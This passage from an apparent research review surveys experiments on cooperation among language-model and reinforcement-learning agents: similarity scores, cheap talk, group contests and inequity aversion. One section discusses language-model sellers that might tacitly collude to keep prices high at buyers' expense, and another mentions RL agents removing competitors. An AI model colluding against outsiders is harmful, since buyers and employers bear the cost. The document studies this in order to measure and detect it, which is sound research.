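A developer deciding how much of an agent to open to inspection therefore needs to know what kind of game the agent will play. Both papers assume that only one side can simulate the other, and that the simulated agent behaves the same in the test as in the real interaction. The second assumption may become harder to satisfy as agents get better at recognising tests.

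### Similarity scores

Agents that reason alike may be able to cooperate without predicting each other's moves. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* by giving language models a score from 0% to 100% that supposedly measured how similarly the two players reason about strategic problems. They also told the models that each player was trying to maximise its own points and that both could see the score.

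Nine models played a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma in which mutual cooperation gave each player 2 and mutual defection gave each 1, while a lone defector got 3 and a lone cooperator got 0. Without a score, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. With a score, six models never cooperated at 0%, reached full cooperation between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score, and GPT-4o chose more or less at random throughout. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80%, but never at higher scores. There were only ten answers per score, so that 70% has a standard error of about 15 percentage points.

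Many of the models treated the score s as the probability that the other player would make the same choice, and assumed that the other player would otherwise defect. Cooperating then has an expected payoff of 2s and defecting always gives 1, so cooperating is better when s is above 50%. When Kundu and colleagues raised the payoff for mutual cooperation to 5 or 10, and the payoff for defecting against a cooperator to 6 or 11, this threshold fell to 20% or 10% respectively. Three of the five models they retested began to cooperate almost fully at scores between 10% and 30%.

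Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound. It is sound under *evidential decision theory*, because a player's decision to cooperate is evidence that a similar player will cooperate too. Under *causal decision theory*, players should defect, because neither player's choice causes the other's and defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does. GPT-5.4 mini reasoned in the second way and concluded that a player who thinks the same way will also see that defecting is better.

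A high similarity score means that the other player will probably do the same thing as me. If the other player will copy whatever I do, I am choosing between the payoff for mutual cooperation and the payoff for mutual defection. The first is higher in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Stag Hunt and Chicken, so a high score should favour cooperation in all three. In Chicken, the reassurance discussed earlier gives a driver a reason to go straight, whereas a high similarity score gives the driver a reason to swerve, because going straight would probably cause a crash.

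The results for Chicken mostly fit this prediction. In Kundu and colleagues' version, each driver got 0 if both swerved and −10 if they crashed. If only one swerved, that driver got −1 and the other got 1. Without a score, most of the five models swerved about 90% of the time, which matches the equilibrium in which both drivers choose at random. With a score, they usually swerved every time. When both drivers do this, their expected combined payoff rises from −0.2 to 0.

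### When a low score does harm

In the Stag Hunt, low scores affected the models' choices more than high ones. Two stag hunters got 5 each, a hare hunter always got 3, and a lone stag hunter got nothing. The models already hunted stag often without a score, so a high score could raise that rate only a little, while a low one made them more cautious. Claude Haiku 4.5 hunted stag less often at every score below 80% than with no information, although its rate never fell below 50%.

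A low score discourages cooperation only when a player needs the other to make the same choice, as in a stag hunt. If a partner who doesn't match will hunt hare, hunting stag is worth 5s, where s is the score, and hunting hare is worth 3, so a score below 60% is a reason to hunt hare. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting is the best choice whatever the other player does. A model without a score already defects, and a low score gives it no reason to change.

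Claude's results do not establish a sign reversal at any single score. Its peak in the Prisoner's Dilemma came at exactly 80%, while its losses in the Stag Hunt came below 80%, and Kundu and colleagues do not identify a score that pushed it in opposite directions. But their payoffs imply that such a score exists for a model that follows the simple reasoning above:

| Score of 55% | Expected payoff from cooperating | Expected payoff from not cooperating | Change from behaviour without a score |
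|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 2 × 0.55 = 1.10 | 1 | from defect to cooperate |
| Stag Hunt | 5 × 0.55 = 2.75 | 3 | from stag to hare |

If both players reason this way, the score raises their total payoff from 2 to 4 in the Prisoner's Dilemma and lowers it from 10 to 6 in the Stag Hunt. The two choices are worth the same at a score of 50% in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 60% in the Stag Hunt. The experiment tested both of these scores but none between them, so testing 55% would be an easy way to look for the reversal.

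The harm in the Stag Hunt depends on assuming that a dissimilar partner will hunt hare. Kundu and colleagues also propose a formal model in which a player who considers changing strategy expects the other to make the same change with a probability equal to the similarity score. In this model, mutual stag hunting is stable at every score, but mutual hare hunting is stable only at scores up to 60%. A low score therefore gives no reason to switch to hare if both hunters already expect each other to choose stag.

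In Chicken, a low similarity score can make a model less likely to swerve. At a score of 0%, Gemma 4 never swerved, apparently because a completely different driver would not make the same choice. If an experimenter told two copies of Gemma 4 that they had nothing in common, both would go straight and crash.

Scores were also less effective in groups. In a three-player public goods game with a multiplier of 1.5, the formal model again has a threshold of 50%, but only Gemini 3 Flash contributed at high rates at scores of 60% and above. DeepSeek V4 Pro's and Gemma's contribution rates never exceeded 42%, and Claude contributed nothing. Kundu and colleagues point out that at a score of 50%, there is only a 25% chance that both other players will also contribute. This should not deter a player who maximises expected payoff, because each extra contribution returns 0.5 to that player whether or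 not the third player contributes. The language models may have given too much weight to the outcome in which everyone cooperates.

The wording of a similarity score changed how some models played, but its source mattered surprisingly little. When Kundu and colleagues replaced "similar" with "different" and reversed the percentages, Claude defected at every score and Gemma cooperated only when the difference was 0%. In another test, they told the models which questionnaire or benchmark the score came from. Claude's cooperation then no longer dropped at high scores and was generally high from 60% upward. But Claude and Gemini also cooperated when the score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls. Only DeepSeek and Gemma treated these scores as noise, and they still sometimes cooperated when a random score reached 100%.

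An agent that relies on a meaningless score can cooperate with a partner that will defect. Even scores that measure something real may not help much. Kundu and colleagues tested scores calculated from the models' actual answers to questions, in a game where mutual defection gives each player 1 point. Pairs averaged 1.73 points per player when the questions were moral dilemmas, but only 1.02 when they were expert-level academic questions, on which the models often disagreed.

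### Messages between language models

Game theorists use *cheap talk* to mean messages that don't directly affect anyone's payoff and don't bind anyone. In the four-player Stag Hunt of *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, cheap talk could reassure players that the others would hunt stag. Each player got 10 points if all four hunted stag, while a player who hunted hare always got 3. Hunting stag was therefore worthwhile only if the chance that all three others would hunt stag too was above 30%. If each decides independently, each must be at least 67% likely to hunt stag.

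One-word messages met this need almost completely in the groups of four different models described earlier. They also helped groups made up of two same-family pairs, where cooperation rose from 52.2% to 100%, raising the average payoff from 17.9 to the maximum of 30.

The same paper also tested messages in a ten-round public goods game with punishment. Each of the four players received 20 tokens per round, and each token spent on punishment took 3 from the target. The third and fourth columns below give the reported results. The last column is calculated from the rules as the difference between what each player would have earned from the contributions alone and what they actually earned.

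| Multiplier | Messages | Share of tokens contributed | Payoff per player | Implied loss to punishment per player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | no | 48% | 184.4 | 73 |
| 1.6 | yes | 71% | 127.5 | 158 |
| 4 | no | 55% | 457.9 | 72 |
| 4 | yes | 100% | 480.0 | 320 |

At a multiplier of 1.6, messages raised contributions but lowered the players' payoffs. The extra contributions added about 28 tokens per player, while losses from punishment grew by about 85. Messages increased cooperation in both this game and the Stag Hunt, but had opposite effects on payoffs.

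The paper's explanation is that agents who signalled an intention to cooperate became targets for exploitation and punishment. Messages may also have raised expectations, so that agents punished anyone who fell short. In the large punishment experiment with people, by contrast, groups that could chat did consistently better with punishment, perhaps because they used the chat to coordinate it.

The size of the loss is uncertain. Players without messages averaged 184.4 tokens in this experiment, but the untrained control group in the paper's curriculum experiment averaged 211.7 in the same game, also without messages. This 27-token difference is about half of the 57-token drop that the paper attributes to messages.

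The result at a multiplier of 4 is harder to believe. If everyone contributed everything and nobody punished, each player would earn 800 tokens, but the paper describes a payoff of 480 as optimal collective welfare. At that payoff, players who always contributed the maximum would each have lost 320 tokens to punishment. Either the agents punished full contributors very heavily, or at least one of the reported figures is wrong. A higher multiplier should make messages more beneficial, because each extra contribution is worth more to the group, but this comparison is weak evidence that it did.

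*Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* reports more favourable results. Four small models, of 7 to 9 billion parameters each, played ten-round games in pairs. The games had six versions, which presented the situation as, for example, a business or a social interaction. Before each round, each agent wrote a one-sentence message without seeing the other's. Most of the payoff gains mentioned earlier came from two of the models.

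| Game | Average payoff per round, without → with messages | Average gain for Qwen and Granite | Average gain for Falcon and Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 2.34 → 2.74 | 0.67 | 0.13 |
| Snowdrift (Chicken) | 2.25 → 2.81 | 1.05 | 0.08 |
| Stag Hunt | 3.38 → 4.37 | 1.88 | 0.08 |
| Harmony | 3.40 → 4.43 | 2.02 | 0.05 |

Without messages, most Qwen and Granite agents switched between cooperating and defecting every round, even in Harmony, where cooperating is always the better choice. The two players often switched in step, cooperating together in one round and defecting together in the next. Messages largely stopped the switching. Averaged over all models and games, agents changed their action between rounds 63.8% of the time without messages and 18.9% of the time with them.

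Much of the benefit therefore came from correcting erratic play, which would raise payoffs in any game where steady cooperation is good for both players. Falcon and Gemma were less erratic, so their gains better indicate how messages affect competent players. These gains are small, and in Harmony neither model's gain is clearly different from zero.

The paper also reports five reversals, but these concern how steadily agents repeated an action. In five of the 96 combinations of model, game and presentation, messages made agents switch significantly more often. All five involved Falcon or Gemma in the social or team versions. They do not show that messages reduced cooperation or payoffs. (The payoff figures do average over the six presentations, so they could conceal a loss in one of them.)

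Part of the steadying effect did not depend on the messages' content. A real message lowered Qwen's expected rate of switching by 13 percentage points, and unrelated sentences in its place, such as a statement that the sky is blue, still lowered it by 7. The effect of content varied with the partner's last move. A selfish message, compared with one about mutual benefit, made Gemma less steady if its partner had just cooperated but steadier if its partner had just defected.

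In Snowdrift, messages reduced mutual defection from 25% to 6% of rounds, whereas scripted promises increased crashes in the one-shot Chicken scenarios. The Snowdrift agents played repeatedly, and both sent messages, so neither was acting on a one-sided assurance.

Repetition also appears to change the effect of messages in *When Numbers Start Talking*, where GPT-4o played agents with cooperative or selfish personalities. Messages reduced cooperation between a cooperative agent and a selfish one in the one-shot Stag Hunt and the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. In ten-round games, such pairs cooperated more in the final round when they could use ordinary language. The agents did not know each other's personality, so in a one-shot game the cooperative agent may have learned from a message that its partner was selfish. Over ten rounds, the selfish agent had time to learn that it could benefit from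 cooperating.

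## Cooperation within a group at the expense of outsiders

In the games described so far, the players were usually the only people who gained or lost, so anything that raised their total payoff was an improvement. Soldiers in an army and companies in a cartel also cooperate, but at other people's expense. Whether helping them cooperate is good depends on whose payoffs one counts.

### A contest for a fixed prize

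Economists study this problem with *group contests*. In a typical one, from Heine and Strobel (2020), in *Reward and punishment in a team contest*, two groups of four buy lottery tickets at one token each. The computer draws a ticket, and each member of the group that owns it receives 100 tokens. A group's chance of winning is

own tickets / (own tickets + the other group's tickets).

Each ticket improves the chances of all four members of a group, so tickets are a public good within the group, and members are tempted to free-ride. But each ticket also lowers the other group's chances by the same amount, and one of the groups will get the prize anyway, so the eight players together lose every token spent on tickets.

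Suppose each group buys 25 tickets, which is the equilibrium for selfish players. Each group has an even chance of winning, so a player who pays a quarter of the group's cost expects 50 − 6.25 = 43.75 tokens. If both groups buy 100 tickets instead, the chances are still even, but each player now pays 25 tokens and expects only 50 − 25 = 25, which is 18.75 fewer than before.

Heine and Strobel also ran a version without a rival, in which 25 blank tickets replaced the other group's. If the computer drew a blank, nobody got the prize. The table shows how total expected payoffs change when a group goes from 25 tickets to 100.

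| What the group faces | Change for the group | Change for the rivals | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 blank tickets | +45 | no rivals | +45 |
| Rivals who stay at 25 tickets | +45 | −120 | −75 |
| Rivals who also go from 25 to 100 | −75 | −75 | −150 |

A researcher who recorded only the first group's payoffs would see the same gain of 45 in the first two rows.

The two groups face each other in a Prisoner's Dilemma. If buying 25 tickets counts as cooperating and buying 100 as defecting, the payoffs per group are T = 220, R = 175, P = 100 and S = 55. Cooperating well within a group therefore amounts to defecting against the other group, and defecting earns a group more whatever the other group does.

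### Punishment inside rival groups

Abbink, Brandts and colleagues (2010), in *Intergroup Conflict and Intra-group Punishment in an Experimental Contest Game*, found that letting players punish teammates increased spending on a contest, which was already above the equilibrium. In theory, the option to punish should not affect how much selfish players spend. Heine and Strobel put the increase in spending at up to 60%. Sheremeta (2015), in *Behavior in Group Contests*, reports that spending with punishment reached as much as nine times the selfish equilibrium. In the lottery above, that would be 225 tickets per group, or about 56 tokens per player for an expected prize of 50.

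In a public goods game, the gains from extra contributions can cover the cost of some punishment. In a contest between groups, each extra token spent reduces the two groups' combined earnings by one token, as if the multiplier were zero. If punishment raises spending in a contest, the groups lose both the extra tokens and the cost of punishing.

Heine and Strobel tested punishment and rewards with and without a rival. Their 372 participants played for 15 rounds. For each token a player spent rewarding or punishing a teammate, that teammate gained or lost one. The table gives the average number of tickets per player per round, calculated from the overspending that Heine and Strobel report.

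| Available tools | With a rival group | Without a rival |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.7 | 16.6 |
| Punishment | 30.4 | 22.6 |
| Rewards | 36.2 | 35.0 |
| Both | 54.6 | 35.1 |
| *Best for everyone counted* | *0* | *18.75* |

When groups had a rival, punishment did not raise spending on tickets as it had for Abbink and colleagues. Average spending was lower with punishment, although the difference could easily be chance. The results may differ because punishment cost less relative to its effect in the earlier experiment. Players still ended up worse off on average with punishment, because they saved 5.3 tokens per round on tickets but spent 4.7 on punishing teammates and lost another 4.7 when teammates punished them.

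Groups with both tools earned the least, about 22% less than participants in the other treatments. They spent more on tickets than the expected prize was worth. The rewards themselves cannot explain this loss, since they only moved tokens between players.

These tools did not clearly help in the games without a rival either. Players without the tools already bought nearly the best number of tickets, so there was little free-riding to correct. Rewards led players to buy far more than that, which at these averages lowers the expected payoff from the lottery from about 56 to 50 tokens. A fairer comparison would use a game in which groups without the tools contribute too little.

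### Talking within groups and between them

Communication has the same problem, but it can also help solve it. *Communication and efficiency in competitive coordination games* (Cason, Sheremeta and Zhang, 2012) studied a contest between groups in which only the lowest effort in each group counted. Any effort above that minimum is wasted, so the game inside each group resembles a Stag Hunt. Talking usually helps in such games when there is no rival group.

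Each group had three players, and each member of the winning group received 60 francs, an experimental currency. The same two groups competed for 30 rounds. Without communication, any effort from 0 to 15 is an equilibrium if every player chooses it. Everyone does best at 0, where each group still has an even chance of winning the prize. But if communication lets each group act as a single player, the only equilibrium is 15, the most wasteful one.

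The team later tested what happens when only one group can talk. Cason, Sheremeta and Zhang (2015), in *Asymmetric and Endogenous Within-Group Communication in Competitive Coordination Games*, report these averages per player:

| Who could chat with their teammates | Effort | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Neither group | 11.18 | 18.82 |
| One group: those who could chat | 13.99 | 22.71 |
| One group: those who could not | 11.30 | 12.01 |
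| Both groups | 20.13 | 9.87 |

When both groups could chat, teammates matched one another's efforts more closely, so each group wasted less effort. But payoffs fell by almost half. Average effort exceeded 15, which the theory does not predict. Players often urged their teammates to compete and win, and effort tended to be higher when they did.

Letting members of rival groups talk to each other had the opposite effect, making competition less destructive and raising payoffs. Communication therefore helped or harmed the same kind of players in the same contest, depending on who could talk to whom.

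This pattern seems to extend beyond contests in which the lowest effort counts. Leibbrandt and Sääksvuori (2012), in *Communication in intergroup conflicts*, also found that groups spent significantly more on conflict when people could talk only to their own side. Sheremeta's review reports that talking across groups can also reduce conflict in contests where members' efforts add up.

Groups are unlikely to give up the harmful kind of communication voluntarily. In another treatment, Cason and colleagues let 72 players vote twice, ten rounds apart, on whether to open a chat channel for their own group. In the first vote 65 were in favour, and in the second 68 were. Opening a channel required a unanimous vote within the group, and 17 of the 24 groups opened one the first time and 20 the second. The theory predicts that, for a group that cares only about its own payoff, chatting is never worse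 than staying silent, whatever the other group does, but both groups would be better off if neither could chat.

### Collusion

An agreement between rivals to compete less is good for everyone only if nobody else benefits from their competition. In an experiment on team tournaments, Sutter and Strassmair (2009) found that talk within teams raised effort and talk between teams lowered it, much as in the contests above. But they describe the reduction in effort as collusion. If the teams were sales departments competing for a bonus, an agreement to work less would benefit the staff and hurt their employer. Cason and colleagues note that the extra effort from talk within teams raised efficiency in Sutter and Strassmair's design but lowered it in their own.

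In a market, the outsiders are the buyers. Suppose two sellers can make a product for 2 coins and charge either 4 or 6. Six buyers each want one unit. Four would pay up to 8 coins and two would pay up to 5. Buyers choose the cheaper seller and split evenly if the prices are equal. A buyer's gain is the most they would pay minus the price.

| Prices | Sellers' profits | Buyers' total gain | Total for everyone |
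|---|---|---|---|
| Both charge 4 | 6 and 6 | 18 | 30 |
| One charges 4, the other 6 | 12 and 0 | 18 | 30 |
| Both charge 6 | 8 and 8 | 8 | 24 |

The sellers are in a Prisoner's Dilemma, where cooperating means charging 6. If they play once, each charges 4. An intervention that gets them to cooperate raises their combined profit from 12 to 16 but costs the buyers 10. Total welfare falls by 6 because two buyers who value the product at 5, which is 3 more than it costs to make, no longer buy it. The other four buyers each pay 2 coins more, but that money goes to the sellers, so it doesn't change total welfare.

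The sellers' payoff matrix doesn't include the buyers, so an agent that learned to cooperate from such matrices could not distinguish this market from a game in which cooperation harms no one. Most of the language models in the similarity experiments cooperated in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma once they believed the other player reasoned as they did. Two sellers that use the same model might keep prices high because of the same belief, without exchanging messages.

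A test of language model sellers should therefore compare their prices with two benchmarks: the price that selfish sellers would charge in a single round and the price that maximises their joint profit. In the example these are 4 and 6, so an average price of 5 would be halfway to full collusion. Higher profits alone don't prove collusion, because a seller can also earn more by cutting costs, which doesn't harm buyers.

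### When rivalry helps

Competition between groups can also be useful, because it gives people a reason to stop free-riding. Sheremeta describes a field experiment by Erev and colleagues in an orange grove. Some workers earned money for the oranges they picked themselves, others shared their team's earnings equally, and a third group could win a bonus if their team picked more than another team. Output was 35% higher when teams competed, and the extra oranges, unlike lottery tickets, had value. Output also tended to rise over time when teams competed and to fall in the other two arrangements.

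Competition may increase cooperation within groups even when there is no prize and no group takes money from another. Tan and Bolle, whose work Sheremeta also discusses, found that cooperation within groups increased when they competed only for a higher rank. Later studies found that telling groups how they compared with others could have the same effect.

Rivalry may also affect language models. In *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, Tonini and Galke (2025) had six copies of the same model play repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas, with the payoffs from the matrix at the start and neutral names for the two actions. Each of three small models played five tournaments under each of three conditions. In the first, every agent played every other and tried to maximise its own score. In the second, agents were split into two teams of three, played only against the other team, and tried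 to maximise their team's score. In the third, agents played both teammates and rivals, and tried to maximise both their own score and their team's.

| Share of cooperative choices | Repeated play only | Team competition only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 22% | 23% | 32% |
| Phi4 | 21% | 13% | 43% |
| Cogito | 50% | 59% | 55% |

Qwen3 and Phi4 cooperated more under the combination than under either condition alone, mostly because teammates cooperated with each other. They also cooperated more in the first round of a match, before they could identify the other player as a teammate or a rival. Cogito cooperated most when it played only against rivals, but it also did worst on questions about the game, so its choices may not reflect a strategy.

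The experiment does not show that rivalry caused the increase, because the agents' goals changed along with the matches. An agent that wants its team to score highly has the same incentives as a full altruist, so it should cooperate with a teammate even if there is no other team. To isolate the effect of rivalry, researchers could give a single team the same shared goal and then add a second team.

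Tonini and Galke did not compare scores, because agents could leave a match early and so played different numbers of rounds. Total points per round probably rose for Qwen3 and Phi4, since every extra cooperative choice in this game adds to the two players' combined payoff. In a contest for a fixed prize, by contrast, more cooperation within each team could leave both teams worse off.

Researchers should therefore name the affected parties before they measure welfare, including anyone who is not a player, such as buyers or an employer. Otherwise, they can choose whose welfare to count based on which result they prefer. For example, when only one group could chat in the experiment by Cason and colleagues, its members' average payoff was 3.9 francs higher than without any chat (a difference that could be chance), the silent group's was 6.8 lower, and the average over both groups was about 1.5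 lower.

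## Agents trained by reinforcement learning

A reinforcement learning agent learns by adjusting its *policy*, the rule that turns observations into actions, to collect more reward in future. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn in the same environment at the same time. Each agent's situation keeps changing as the others learn, so behaviour that brought high reward early in training may no longer do so later.

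Cooperating in a matrix game is a single choice, but in a *sequential social dilemma* it is a policy that an agent carries out over many steps. The agent has to learn how to cooperate as well as whether cooperating increases its reward. An intervention can therefore change how much agents cooperate without changing their incentives, by making cooperation or defection easier to learn.

### Gathering and Wolfpack

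Leibo and colleagues showed this in 2017 with two games. In Gathering, the apple-collecting game described earlier, an agent hit twice by its rival's beam leaves the game for a while. Firing earns no reward itself, so an agent benefits only by having the apples to itself while its rival is gone. Agents fired more when apples were scarce and when hits removed the rival for longer.

In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey. When one wolf touches the prey, every wolf within a certain distance receives a reward, and the reward is larger if both are within that distance. Cooperating means hunting together, and defecting means hunting alone.

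Leibo and colleagues found that giving agents larger neural networks increased defection in Gathering and decreased it in Wolfpack. When they measured the payoffs, they found Prisoner's Dilemmas in both games, so from payoff order alone one would expect the intervention to have similar effects in both.

The proposed explanation is that a larger network helps an agent learn whichever behaviour is harder. In Gathering, defecting is harder because the agent has to aim at a moving rival, whereas it can collect apples while almost ignoring the other player. In Wolfpack, cooperating is harder because a wolf has to find its partner first or wait for it near the prey, whereas a lone wolf only has to catch the prey.

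They also changed two other features of the agents:

| Change to the agents | Defection in Gathering | Defection in Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|
| Larger network | more | less |
| Larger batch of stored experience | less | less |
| More weight on future rewards | more | more |

The batch is the store of recent experience from which an agent learns. Increasing its size from 100,000 to 1,000,000 steps reduced defection in both games, so it did not produce a reversal. A larger batch contains more examples of the other agent's behaviour. Leibo and colleagues suggest that in Gathering these help agents dodge the beam more than they help them aim it, while in Wolfpack they help agents coordinate.

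Patient agents defected more in both of these games, although patience helps to sustain cooperation in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In Gathering, this is probably because firing at a rival takes time now and brings extra apples only later. When apples were very abundant, even patient agents did not learn to defect, because one agent could not collect them all alone.

The effect of network size on how often agents defect reverses between environments, but its effect on welfare may not, since the comparison measured beam firing and lone hunting instead of total reward. The comparison also involved only two network sizes, and the standard network had just two layers of 32 units. A much larger network could presumably learn both to aim and to hunt in a pair, and enlarging it further might then have little effect. Repeating the experiment with modern agents over a wide range of sizes would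 take little compute.

### Dislike of unequal rewards

Researchers can also change what agents want. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, trained groups of five agents that disliked unequal rewards. They adapted a model by the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, in which agent i learns from the reward

uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N − 1) × Σ max(eⱼ − eᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) × Σ max(eᵢ − eⱼ, 0).

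Here rᵢ is the agent's own reward at that step, N is the number of agents, and each sum runs over the other agents. The e terms are running totals of each agent's rewards in which older rewards count for less. They are necessary because two agents seldom eat an apple at the same moment. The weight α sets the penalty for being behind another agent, which resembles envy, and β sets the penalty for being ahead, which resembles guilt.

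Hughes and colleagues got their best results with an envy weight of α = 5 and a guilt weight of β = 0.05. Suppose one agent has a running total of 8 points and the other four have 4 each. Each agent behind loses 5 points per step, while the agent ahead loses only 0.2. An apple is worth 1 point, so envy is a very strong motive and guilt is a mild one.

The agents played two games. In Cleanup, a public goods problem, apples grow in an orchard only if agents remove waste from a separate body of water, which earns them no points. In Harvest, a common-pool resource problem, apples grow back faster when more apples are nearby, and they never grow back in an area that agents have stripped bare. In both games, an agent can give up 1 point to take 50 points away from another agent.

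| Effect compared with ordinary selfish agents | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Dislike of being ahead | large gain | small gain |
| Dislike of being behind | no gain | large gain, with heavy losses to fines |

Dislike of being ahead helped in both games, but by different amounts. Dislike of being behind helped in Harvest. It had no positive effect in Cleanup but was not shown to do harm there, so none of the four results is a sign reversal.

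Guilt about being ahead of the others helps an agent learn to cooperate more in Cleanup than in Harvest. In Cleanup, an agent that feels this guilt can relieve it by cleaning, which produces apples for the others. In groups of five such agents, two consistently cleaned large amounts of waste. In Harvest, whether an agent is ahead depends on the arrangement of the apples, which changes quickly, so guilt is a poor guide to when the agent should stop eating.

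An agent that dislikes being behind has a reason to fine whoever is ahead. Fining works in Harvest because the fined agent can avoid further fines by eating less. In Cleanup, a fine may discourage an agent from staying in the orchard, but it doesn't show the agent that cleaning would help.

The timing of the penalties also mattered. In Cleanup, the penalty for being ahead stopped helping when Hughes and colleagues delayed it. In Harvest, the penalty for being behind also had to coincide with overconsumption. These preferences therefore seem to work partly as an early warning, since an agent receives the penalty long before the shared resource runs out.

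Envy and guilt also differ in how many agents need to have them. One envious agent in a group of five was enough to make Harvest sustainable. Guilt worked only when a large proportion of the group felt it, because selfish agents could exploit the guilty ones.

Each fine takes 51 points from the group, the value of 51 apples. The number of apples eaten in Harvest therefore overstates the benefit of envy, although the group's total reward also rose.

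Measures of sustainability can also mislead. *Gossip Agents* (2026) describes a version of Harvest in which agents can temporarily remove one another from play. Earlier research found that they eventually use this power to reduce the number of competitors, so the remaining agents can harvest without exhausting the apples even though none of them has learned restraint.

Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, studied these preferences again with a newer learning algorithm. The agents of Hughes and colleagues could see each other's rewards, which real agents usually cannot. Mohamed and colleagues instead had each agent learn a model that predicts its own rewards and use it to estimate how well others are doing from what it sees happen to them.

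The three test games were Clean Up, Commons Harvest and Escape Room. In Escape Room, some agents must give up reward to pull a lever so that others can leave. In each game, the best version of the method beat ordinary selfish agents on total reward and on *Nash welfare*, a measure based on multiplying the agents' rewards, which falls sharply if any agent gets almost nothing. This does not show that a single preference works in every game, because the best version could differ between games.

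Inequity aversion worked best when agents also estimated future rewards. Without these estimates, an agent that had just cleaned the river would look badly off, even though it would soon have apples to eat. In Clean Up, inequity-averse agents that estimated others' rewards produced more than those that saw the true rewards, and their worst-off agent received more than twice as much.

Commons Harvest was the exception. Agents that saw the true rewards produced the most there, but one agent received almost all of the increase. The total rose but Nash welfare did not, so whether seeing the true rewards helped depends on whether the measure of success includes fairness.

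### Shared rewards and Melting Pot

A simpler way to make agents account for each other's payoffs is to train every agent on the group's average reward. This is full altruism, since every payoff counts equally. It removes the conflict of interest during training, but the agents may later interact with others that do not share their goal.

*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduces a set of tests for this problem. Each test combines a *substrate*, meaning the map and rules of a game, with a *background population* of agents with fixed policies. The agents being tested, called the *focal population*, can train with each other on the substrate for any length of time, but they never train with the background population and cannot learn during the test.

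There are three kinds of test:

- In *resident* mode, focal agents are the majority and must cope with a few strangers.
- In *visitor* mode, they are the minority and may have to fit in with unfamiliar conventions.
- In *universalization* mode, copies of one focal agent fill every position, which reveals what would happen if everyone behaved like that agent.

In 2021, Leibo and colleagues evaluated three learning algorithms on 21 substrates and about 85 tests. They trained a selfish version of each algorithm and, except in games where one player's gain is always another's loss, a *prosocial* version with shared rewards. The score is the average reward of the focal agents.

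Overall, prosocial agents scored lower than selfish ones. But in Clean Up, only prosocial agents did significantly better than agents that acted at random.

Part of the explanation is *credit assignment*, the problem of working out which actions led to a reward. Suppose seven agents share their rewards equally, and eating an apple earns one point. An agent that eats an apple receives only one seventh of a point, and it receives the same amount whenever any of the other six eats one. Its reward is therefore a much weaker signal about its own actions. The agent may even become what researchers call a *lazy agent*, which learns to do nothing useful because the others keep earning rewards for it.

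In Clean Up, even selfish agents face a credit-assignment problem. Cleaning earns no immediate reward, and many of the apples that grow as a result go to agents that stayed in the orchard. A selfish agent therefore gets a clear signal not to clean. Shared rewards probably helped in this game, despite making learning harder, because they give each agent a signal to clean, even though it is noisy.

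Language model agents can make a similar mistake. *OpenSocialJax* (2026) tested several in an open-ended version of Cleanup. After a successful trial, some decided to leave the cleaning to others, perhaps because they attributed their high reward mostly to harvesting. GPT-6-Sol and three other models cleaned less in later trials and earned less, while Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemma 4 31B kept cleaning.

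Prosocial agents also did badly in Melting Pot because they had trained only with other prosocial agents. In versions of the Stag Hunt and of Bach or Stravinsky, a game where players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes, two of the prosocial algorithms did about as well in training as their selfish counterparts. In the tests they scored much closer to random play, because they had never learned to deal with defectors.

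Sharing rewards raised the focal agents' average reward in Clean Up and lowered it in several other games, which looks like a sign reversal. The main weakness is that each algorithm had only one training run per substrate. Results can vary a lot between runs, so the evidence for any single game is limited. The advantage in Clean Up is more convincing, however, because it appeared only in prosocial agents.

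The score also leaves out what the background population earns. Leibo and colleagues found that, in tests where focal agents were not the majority, background agents usually earned more alongside prosocial agents. Total welfare can therefore be higher even when the focal score is lower, as it was when the altruist cooperated with a defector in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma.

The background population did not always benefit. In Chemistry, where agents must keep chemical reactions running, and Collaborative Cooking, prosocial agents had not learned the task properly and made poor partners. In Chicken, the background agents' average reward rose greatly, but rewards became slightly less equal among them, probably because only some of them found a prosocial agent to exploit.

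Results from a later Melting Pot contest suggest another problem with high scores. In *Beyond the high score*, Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) analysed entries from 23 teams on 51 tests the teams had not seen. The organisers had labelled each test with the cooperative abilities it demanded, such as reciprocity or following conventions. For each entry, Tešić and colleagues estimated seven of these abilities and a *base chance*, which represents how well the entry does when a test does not demand an ability.

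Their model predicts a score by multiplying seven numbers, one for each ability. Each number is the entry's ability if the test demands it and the base chance if it does not. A small difference in base chance can therefore make up for a large difference in ability:

| Entry | Base chance | Reciprocity | Predicted score, no demands | Predicted score, reciprocity demanded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.37 |
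| B | 0.90 | 0.7 | 0.48 | 0.37 |

These two entries are invented, but the real results followed a similar pattern. The top entries had higher base chances, while some lower-scoring entries were better at reciprocating and following conventions. The winning entry used a policy its team had written by hand for specific games, which was possible because Melting Pot tests agents with new players but under familiar rules.

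The estimates of individual abilities are less certain than the pattern in base chances. Tešić and colleagues kept only demands that were associated with lower scores, and some of these appeared in few tests. They also did not account for differences between the games, so an entry that appears to lack reciprocity could have done badly for other reasons in the games that required it.

### Learning to steer the other player

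An ordinary learning agent updates its policy as if the other player's policy were fixed. *Opponent shaping* accounts for the other player's learning. The best-known method, from 2018, is Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness, or LOLA. A LOLA agent predicts the other player's next update and chooses its own policy partly to influence that update.

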